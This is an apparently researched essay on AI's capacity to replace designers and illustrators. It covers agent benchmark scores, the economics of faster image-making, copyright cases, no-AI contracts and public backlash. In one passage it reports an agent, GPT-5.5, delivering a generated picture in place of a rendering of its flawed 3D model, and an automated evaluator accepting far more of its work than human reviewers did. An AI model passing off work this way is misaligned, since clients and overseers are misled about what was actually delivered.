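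In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in results released on 9 November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, so a client's choice of tool could double the chance of getting usable work.

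Part of the increase up to July came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and had a second agent criticise the work so the first could revise it. A company could do the same, so the higher scores still reflect what clients can get.

The overall score combines design with everything else in the index. If graphic design made up 24 of the 240 projects, for example, Fable 5.2 could have completed all of them or none and still scored 41.3%. In the 2025 results, most of the few successes were creative projects, including logos and images for advertisements. Agents did badly at architecture and game development, where they had to check how something looked from several angles or how it worked in use. Logo designers therefore probably face more competition from agents than 3D artists do, though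 very few projects succeeded that year.

Cost also limits which jobs are worth giving to an agent. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends the full $150, then hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. With a 15.8% chance of success, trying the agent first saves money on average only if the freelancer would charge more than about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). With a 41.3% chance and the same budget, the threshold falls to about $363, still well above the median project's $200. The real threshold may be lower, because many attempts would cost less than the limit and Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for the version before it. A café owner who only needs a menu picture can use an ordinary image generator for far less.

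### From a good picture to usable artwork

The image generators of 2022 had difficulty following an exact brief. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could mix up the colours when a user asked for a red cube on top of a blue one, which would matter to an advertiser with a red can and a blue box. Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026) write in *Brief2Design* that recent image models can follow complex instructions, but that the results still depend heavily on how users word the instructions.

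Instructions given by example can be harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's style and asking it to design a graphic. The model produced a graph cluttered with far too much information, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Many clients also specify a style by sending examples of what they like.

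Early generators also struggled to draw the same character twice, which is one reason comic artists on Pixiv faced less competition from AI than illustrators did. In 2025 OpenAI promised more consistent characters, but 14.8% of the work that agents submitted to the Remote Labor Index that year contained inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views. The problem may have been more common than that, because an agent that delivers only one of six pictures leaves nothing to compare it with.

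Changing one detail of a generated picture was awkward in 2022 because a new instruction usually produced a new picture. Someone who liked a cat but wanted its hat to be green could easily get a different cat. Photoshop's Generative Fill later let users confine a change to one area, but that doesn't help when the change affects the whole picture, such as turning afternoon into evening.

One project in the index shows why small changes can be difficult even with better tools. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring, but with a marquise stone, which is pointed at both ends, in place of its rectangular emerald-cut one. The metal prongs that hold the stone had to change too. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because of its crude rounded prongs.

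The text in generated images has improved more clearly. DALL-E 2 often scrambled the letters when a user asked for a sign with particular words. According to Kikuchi and Ogawa, recent models produce legible text and can take account of layout. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. The cluttered graphic suggests that deciding what to leave out is now a bigger problem than spelling the words correctly.

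Designers also need files they can edit. In a layered file, the headline, the figure and the background are separate, so someone can translate the headline without redrawing what is behind it. The image generators of 2022 produced a single flat image. Kikuchi and Ogawa describe newer research systems that generate pictures in transparent layers, or create the background, objects and lettering separately. An agent can also build a layered file in ordinary design software, which the Center for AI Safety provided for its July tests. Agents were unreliable in 2025, when 17.6% of their submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. The July update did not report these figures.

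An attractive picture can also hide problems with a 3D design. In another project, a client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 did better on both the plan and the model, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not have accepted this project, the ring or an animated advertisement as finished work.

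EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported that the newer model, Fable 5.2, ranked first on 55 tasks building interactive 3D scenes, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,204. On the usual Elo scale, a 67-point lead means winning about 60% of comparisons. That is evidence of progress, but the ranking compares AI models with each other, so it doesn't show whether a games studio could use the scenes.

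AI also can't yet evaluate this kind of work reliably. The Center for AI Safety's automated evaluator accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. To catch the bathroom picture, the automated evaluator would have needed to open the 3D file and inspect the model. For now, a client who can't do that needs someone who can, though checking a 3D model takes much less paid time than building one.

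### Working out what the client wants

Many jobs begin before there is a usable brief, but each project in the Remote Labor Index came with a brief from the freelancer who supplied it, which had to contain enough information to complete the work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required teamwork or discussion with the client. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

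Kikuchi and Ogawa, who work for the Japanese company CyberAgent, interviewed six of its designers about how they interpret requests. The designers had 10 to 28 years of experience in work such as banner advertisements, game interfaces, posters and logos. Some requests included detailed specifications or a rough draft, while others gave only the general context and intended audience. The designers filled the gaps by asking questions, looking at similar past projects and using their own judgement.

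They also spent time on the idea before making pictures. One designer begins a logo by writing down and combining keywords, and draws as little as possible until the main words are clear. This designer asks ChatGPT for more keywords but finds that its visual ideas often don't work well. After seeing the first proposals, logo clients sometimes ask to combine parts of two designs. That is difficult if both are finished generated images, because the designer has to cut them apart by hand or start again.

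AI can help with some of this work. Kikuchi and Ogawa built a tool called Brief2Design that sorts a client's request into eight categories, including audience, tone and restrictions, and suggests what might be missing. The designer then chooses the objects, background, wording, lettering and composition separately, and the tool combines them into one image.

The tool works in stages partly to avoid design fixation, in which people become attached to an early example and stop looking for alternatives. A polished picture can encourage this because it looks like a final answer. Kikuchi and Ogawa cite earlier research which found that seeing complete AI-generated images early can leave people with fewer and less varied ideas.

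The researchers had 12 other CyberAgent designers try both Brief2Design and a chat tool with the same image generator. In each task, the designers had 15 minutes to make two different proposals for a client. They gave the AI more varied instructions when they used Brief2Design, but the images were about as varied as those made with the chat tool. With Brief2Design, each image took longer to generate and the designers completed fewer tasks in time. The experiment provides little evidence that working in stages leads to more original designs, though 15 minutes may have been too short for the benefits to appear.

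Fixation is a good reason to pay a designer for the ideas stage, but only if the client recognises the problem. A client who is happy with the first logo a generator produces won't see what a designer would have suggested.

Staff designers have to know many things no brief mentions, such as what their employer published last month and which colours the sales director dislikes. This may help to explain Epoch AI's results. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the requirements that its staff would have had to meet. Hong and colleagues caution that these may have been the easier requirements, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including the two in its title, in which none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 could complete about two fifths of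 a varied set of freelance projects, but it fell short of what one small organisation expects from its staff.

### Why ten times faster doesn't mean a tenth of the designers

An AI tool can also reduce the number of designers by speeding up part of the work. Suppose a designer spends 30% of her hours making images, and AI makes that part ten times faster. Image-making then takes 3% of her original hours, while everything else still takes 70%:

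70% + (30% ÷ 10) = 73%

In a 40-hour week, she saves 10.8 hours. If she fills them with similar work, she produces about 1.37 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.73). Even if images appeared instantly, the figure would rise only to about 1.43, because meetings, layouts and corrections would still take 28 hours.

This does not make her job unnecessary, but an employer with four such designers could now get the same work from the equivalent of 2.92 people and might not replace the next one who leaves.

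The calculation looks much worse for people who spend most of the week making pictures, as many illustrators do. The table starts with 100 people and again assumes that AI makes images ten times faster. The shares of time are invented.

| Share of hours spent making images | Hours needed for the same work | Output per person | People needed if orders stay the same | People needed if orders rise by 50% |
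|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 1.37 times | 73 | 110 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.82 times | 55 | 83 |
| 80% | 28% | 3.57 times | 28 | 42 |

These figures leave out the time people spend checking and repairing what AI produces. If this work took the designer in the first row an extra 5% of her original hours, her output would be 1.28 times what it was instead of 1.37.

### Will cheaper design create enough work?

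The number of designers employed depends on how much clients increase their orders when design work becomes quicker to produce. If 100 designers each produce 1.37 times as much, orders have to rise by 37% to keep all of them employed. A 20% rise would leave work for about 88 designers, and a 50% rise would create work for about 110.

If hourly rates stay the same, the total amount of work for designers rises and falls with clients' total spending. Suppose clients buy 100 designs for £1,000 each, then each design starts to take 27% less time and the price falls by the same proportion, to £730. If orders rise to 137, clients still spend about £100,000, which pays for the same number of designer hours.

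Whether spending rises probably depends on what clients are buying. A bakery needs one logo and won't order three because logos have become cheaper, but a clothing company might pay for 50 versions of an advertisement if each costs much less. Prices also have to fall for spending to rise. An agency that works faster but charges the same fixed fee gives its clients no reason to order more, so it may need fewer designers even if a lower price would have brought in plenty of work.

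Revenue on the Chinese commission platform rose despite lower prices, but most of that growth came from cheap personal orders, which may not predict what companies will do. Total sales on the stock-image site also grew, but sales of images made without AI did not.

The same could happen in design if clients make some of the extra designs themselves. Suppose cheaper design increases demand from 100 orders to 150, but clients use AI to make 30 of those without a designer. Designers get the other 120. At the new speed, that work would take only 88 of the original 100 people, so designers' jobs would fall even though demand for design had grown.

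### How much of the explanation is left?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete self-contained freelance projects. The best agent failed 97.5% of them in October 2025 and 58.7% by November 2026. By this measure, the technical barrier to automating such work fell by about two fifths in about a year.

AI had less left to improve on simple pictures, since it already matched professionals on some advertisements and logos in 2025. It is probably still much further from producing the drawings that concept artists make for modellers. It also remains far from doing the work of staff designers, who work from vague requests. However, the examples of failed 3D work come from July, and Fable 5.2 has since more than doubled the score of the model that produced the best of them.

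The shortcomings of older tools can still explain much of the slow replacement up to 2025, even though the tools improved in 2026. The latest official count of American designers is from May 2025, before the first results from the index. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so employers have had almost no time to reorganise their work around it. If clients are still paying people for simple logos and advertisements at the end of 2027, the quality of the tools will be a much less convincing explanation.

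## What makes clients and studios hold back?

Some clients could use AI for more of their pictures but still pay an artist. The law on AI images is unsettled, many contracts ban them, and customers sometimes protest when they find one. These pressures matter most for a picture that the public will see for years, and very little for a rough sketch that nobody outside the studio will see. If these pressures are a major reason replacement has been slow, AI should be rarer in finished artwork than in early drafts. Surveys of artists suggest that it is, but the limits of the tools would produce the same pattern.

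### Who owns an AI image?

A client who publishes an AI image runs two legal risks. The image may have no copyright, which leaves competitors free to copy it. It may also infringe someone else's copyright, in which case the client could have to withdraw it and pay damages. A generated picture of a dragon that doesn't resemble any existing picture of one carries only the first risk.

American copyright protects only what a human has created. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by applying to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, the courts agreed, and in early 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out, Thaler never claimed that a person had contributed anything to the image. Most designers who use AI would claim that they had contributed, so the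 case does not settle whether they can copyright the images they make with it.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). It also found that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

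The report tested this on a picture of a cat. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the image included what the user asked for, but the software also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe and an out-of-place human hand, none of which the user had requested. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this.

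Jason Allen is challenging that view in court. He used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a Colorado State Fair art competition in 2022. The legal news site Mondaq reports that he compares AI to a camera, since courts have long accepted photographers as authors. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) replied in a January brief that Midjourney generated an array of images and Allen picked his favourite, then revised it modestly in Photoshop and other software. The court had not ruled by July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case.

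Using AI for part of a work doesn't remove copyright protection from the whole. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* (2025) notes that the Office began by stressing this point about AI as an assistive tool. An illustrator who feeds her own drawing into an image generator keeps the copyright in whatever remains visible of it. A designer who combines generated pictures with lettering on a poster can own the arrangement, but a competitor could still copy one of the pictures.

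This gives clients a legal reason to pay for human work at the end of a job, and may be part of why some ask illustrators to redraw AI images. The protection they gain depends on how much the illustrator changes. A faithful tracing adds almost nothing that copyright would cover, while a new pose, costume and background could add a lot. A client who wants to own the picture should therefore give the illustrator more freedom, and probably more paid time, than one who only wants mistakes corrected.

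### Could it infringe someone else's copyright?

Developers trained image generators, often without permission, on pictures by artists, photographers and film studios. They say that American law allows this as fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. No American court had settled the question for image generators by mid-2026. A summary by the law professor Contreras (2026) lists three fair use decisions on AI training as of July, all in cases about text. One judge ruled against the AI developer, and that decision was under appeal. Another ruled that training was fair use but that building a library from pirated books was not. The third ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not developed their evidence, but suggested that such training would usually not be fair use.

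Three lawsuits matter most to artists, and the oldest is *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed it in January 2023 and are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027. The judge will then consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of others in the same position, and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

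Getty Images, which licenses photographs, is suing Stability AI in two countries. In Britain, Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its Stable Diffusion model there, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The court found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

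Getty got permission to appeal that December, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that it is taking the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a key question is whether a model has to store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If it doesn't have to, companies that train their models abroad could still be liable for selling them in Britain.

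The American case is at an earlier stage. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that in April a judge let most of Getty's claims proceed, including the claim that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. She decided only that Getty's allegations would support those claims if proven.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They object to Midjourney's training and to the pictures its users can generate of characters such as Darth Vader. On 29 September 2026 a judge approved a plan for Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that, as of mid-October, the court had not ruled on Midjourney's attempt to remove the claim that it contributed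 to infringement by others. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement.

These defendants all make or distribute AI tools, so the lawsuits pose little direct risk to a magazine that uses one to generate a picture. But the magazine could lose access to a tool or have to pay more for it. Some vendors have also taken on part of their customers' risk. Adobe, for example, offers certain business customers of Firefly protection against copyright claims over its output.

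A client faces more legal risk when its own picture looks like someone else's work. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of the film *Blade Runner 2049*, is suing Tesla over a picture shown at the launch of Tesla's robotaxi in October 2024. Alcon alleges that Tesla used AI to imitate the film's imagery after Alcon refused permission to use it. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reports that the court does not expect to assess fair use properly until summary judgment at the earliest, so Tesla could spend years defending the picture.

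### A mascot and a sale banner

The same legal position can stop one company from using AI and make no difference to another. Suppose a games publisher could save £20,000 in design fees by using AI to create a mascot. The publisher hopes to earn £5 million by licensing the character for toys and a film, but would lose half of that if anyone could legally copy the design. The saving isn't worthwhile if the chance of losing the £2.5 million is more than 0.8% (20,000 ÷ 2,500,000).

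Now suppose a shop needs a banner for a two-week sale, and using AI would save a £600 fee. If a rival copied the picture, the shop might lose £1,000 in sales. On that risk alone, AI is worthwhile unless the chance of copying is above 60%, and few rivals would want a banner that is so soon out of date. The shop still needs to check that the picture doesn't resemble a copyrighted character such as Darth Vader.

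The law therefore gives the most protection to artists who create things clients want to own for a long time, such as characters, logos and book series, and much less to those who make social media pictures. Even for the mascot, the publisher could generate 200 rough ideas, throw them away and hire an artist to design the final character. Only the final version needs copyright, so a studio could follow its lawyers' advice and still book concept artists for fewer days.

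Trademark law reduces the difference further, because a company may be able to protect a logo as a brand even if it can't claim copyright in the drawing. Copyright is a good explanation for why studios are cautious about final character designs, but a poor one for why a café keeps paying for menu pictures.

### What no-AI clauses can do

Many publishers have banned AI by contract. Tor, a large fantasy and science fiction publisher, has no-AI clauses in its contracts with artists and in its contract with the bestselling novelists who write as Ilona Andrews. AI was still used on the cover of their novel *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*.

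When Tor revealed the cover of a novel, readers said that parts of it looked AI-generated, and two artists explained why on Instagram. The novelists asked Tor for proof that a person had made it. On 20 November 2026, *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover* (Ilona, 2026) published Tor's statement that AI had been used in the cover "without the knowledge of either Tor or of the authors". Tor withdrew the design, took responsibility for the failure of its review process and promised a new cover.

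The usual checks had failed. The artist had given Tor's art department a typical-looking sketch. The novelists, who commission a lot of art themselves, normally ask for sketches and notice whether an artist can make revisions. They now plan to request the project files, which may show how a picture developed layer by layer. "We have to vet every individual painting," Ilona wrote, acknowledging that this insults honest artists.

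The clauses had an effect, because Tor gave up a finished cover and will presumably pay for another. But they worked only after observant readers intervened. A famous fantasy author has thousands of such readers, but few people look that closely at a cereal box. For most commercial pictures, a ban depends on the artist's honesty and on whatever checks the client will pay for.

Readers can also be wrong. Ten days before Tor's announcement, fans on Reddit flagged seven illustrations in *Feybound*, a sourcebook for the role-playing game Pathfinder. Entangled Text's *Paizo denies AI art in Feybound after fans flag seven* (2026) reports that the artist denied using AI and that the publisher, Paizo, stood by the artist. Paizo's contracts exclude AI. The dispute hurt the artist even if the denial is true, because some fans will keep doubting it.

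Union agreements give staff artists a different kind of protection. The contract that Animation Guild members ratified in December 2024 requires studios to tell artists about their use of generative AI and to discuss its effects with them if asked. It does not ban AI, and some members of the union's negotiating committee opposed the deal because they thought its AI terms were too weak. These requirements could slow a studio down or embarrass it, but a studio that meets them can still employ fewer artists. The contract also doesn't cover illustrators who sell work to publishers, or the staff of most games companies.

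### Labels on Steam

Stores can require disclosure of AI use without banning it. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, has required developers to say whether their games contain AI-generated material, and it shows their answers to shoppers. In July 2025, Totally Human Media, a games research firm, counted about 7,800 games that disclosed such material, or about 7% of everything on Steam. About a fifth of the games released that year disclosed it. Most of the disclosures mentioned images or other visual material.

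One in five new games on Steam carries the AI label, so the label is not stopping developers from using AI. The figure doesn't show those games' share of the market, because Steam sells thousands of tiny games that hardly anyone buys. Hobbyists with no money for art may have generated pictures they would never have paid an artist to draw.

The rule also leaves out a lot of concept art. In January 2026 Valve clarified that the rule covers material that players see or hear, not tools that only make development more efficient. A studio that generates character variations, rejects them and then models a human-drawn design would have nothing to declare, even if its concept artist lost half her hours.

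### What a label does to a picture's value

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues tested whether people think less of a picture because they believe AI made it. They showed participants paintings that were all AI-generated, but randomly labelled some as human-made. Participants liked the paintings labelled human-made more and rated them higher for beauty, depth and worth. Because the labels were random, the pictures can't explain the difference. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment.

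Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found a similar penalty in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, which reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants devalued art with an AI label even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work, and even when they believed a person had worked on it with the AI. Illustrators who say they used AI for part of a job could therefore face the same penalty.

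The experiments asked participants to look carefully at paintings and told them who or what had made each one. People see most commercial illustration under very different conditions. Someone buying oat milk, for example, sees the carton for a few seconds, and it doesn't name the illustrator. The results probably apply better to art prints and book covers than to packaging.

Research on advertising gives a better idea of what clients stand to gain or lose. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Todri and colleagues used laboratory experiments and a field test to compare ads by human experts with ads that AI had created. The AI ads attracted about a fifth more clicks, but telling people about the AI cut an ad's effectiveness by nearly a third. If both effects applied to the same campaign, a labelled AI ad would get about 20% fewer clicks than a human-made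 one:

1.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.8

The calculation is rough because the two effects may not combine this simply, but it shows that an advertiser can have separate reasons to use AI and to not disclose it. A rule requiring advertisers to label AI images might send some of them back to human designers. Without such a rule, customers' dislike of AI labels protects designers only when customers can recognize AI images unaided.

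### Protests and sales

Public protest has reversed some decisions. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its developer, Sandfall Interactive, had told the organisers it had not used generative AI. But the game had been released with some AI-generated textures, which Sandfall had meant as placeholders and replaced within days. The same month, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew a Christmas advertisement made with AI after viewers mocked it.

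The two companies had different amounts at risk. McDonald's lost a seasonal advertisement that it had paid for. *Clair Obscur* had already sold about five million copies and won Game of the Year at the much larger Game Awards, so losing the other prizes can't have made much difference to Sandfall's income. But most buyers had never heard about the textures, so the sales don't show that buyers would have accepted them.

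Coca-Cola took the opposite course. Many artists condemned its AI-made Christmas advertisement in 2024, but System1, a company that tests advertisements on viewers, gave it the highest possible score. That score doesn't measure sales, and people's affection for Coca-Cola's Christmas lorries, which long predate AI, may have raised it. The protests didn't stop the company from using AI again in 2025.

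Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* was the best-selling game in the US in 2024. In December 2024, players complained about a picture of a zombie Santa who seemed to have six fingers, and in early 2025 Activision said on Steam that it had used generative AI for some of the game's material. Most of the 2024 sales came before either event. They are therefore good evidence that AI pictures don't have to ruin a popular product, but we can learn little from them about how customers respond once they know AI was used.

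Anger also depends on who used AI and how openly. In October 2026, the cartoonist Art Spiegelman disclosed that he had used AI to make a cover sticker for a new edition of his book about the September 11 attacks (Chiu-Tabet, 2026, *Art Spiegelman used AI for the new edition of 9/11 book*). It is hard to say that he cheated anyone, because the book was his own and he told readers himself. A publisher that replaces a freelancer with AI without disclosing it has much more to fear from discovery.

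Reputational risk therefore holds back clients whose customers care who made the pictures, such as publishers of fantasy novels and role-playing games. Large consumer brands appear able to survive a few weeks of criticism, and small businesses seldom attract any.

### Holding back or keeping quiet?

Each of these pressures can also lead people to hide their use of AI. An illustrator may hide it because a publisher bans it, and a studio may limit it to internal drafts because the public is hostile. Envato's survey found that some creative workers already hide AI use from clients. The same thing happens in writing. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that a German publisher cancelled a novel over undisclosed AI use, while another author, who says she has written 370 novels with AI, advises her colleagues not to disclose theirs.

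The studios' case against Midjourney may reveal more. Midjourney wants the studios to disclose how they use generative AI, and in June 2026 a judge ordered them to produce some of this information. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or legally protected. The order covers only AI use that led to pictures and videos for consumers, according to the Ukrainian news report *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026).

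Midjourney objected that this leaves out internal work such as storyboards and early ideas for films, and suggested that the studios may be doing privately what they are suing it for. The studios' lawyer called the request a fishing expedition and said they were not trying to stop AI technology. Midjourney has an obvious interest in making the accusation, and the accusation alone proves nothing. But the limit excludes the stage where a studio could use AI with the least legal and public risk, and where concept artists do much of their work.

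Researchers could learn more from budgets and contract lengths than from policies about whether these pressures mostly prevent AI use or mostly hide it, especially if they could compare studios that ban AI with studios that allow it. If the pressures mostly prevent AI use, clients with strict bans should still be buying about as many hours from artists as they would have without AI. If the pressures mostly hide it, those clients should report very little AI use while their spending on artists falls.

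Checking finished work would help too. Suppose a publisher asked for the project files behind 200 randomly chosen covers, and artists had declared AI use on four of them. If the files showed AI use on 40, the ban would mainly be leading artists to hide it, whereas a count of five would mean the ban was working. The covers have to be chosen at random, because checking only those that readers complain about would miss the most convincing AI images. Some artists might fake their files, so even this check could undercount AI use.

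A list experiment can estimate hidden AI use without asking anyone to admit to it. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked at a weekend last month", and say how many, but not which, are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I delivered an AI-generated image without telling the client". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of the second group have done it, and nobody can tell who they are. The method needs a large sample and respondents who trust it, but it would avoid much of the fear that distorts answers to direct questions.

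The lawsuits could provide another test. If a court rules that training an image generator is fair use, companies that held back over the risk of infringement should start using AI more, and their spending on artists should fall relative to that of companies that never worried about it. If spending hardly changes, either the legal risk was not what held them back or they were already using AI.
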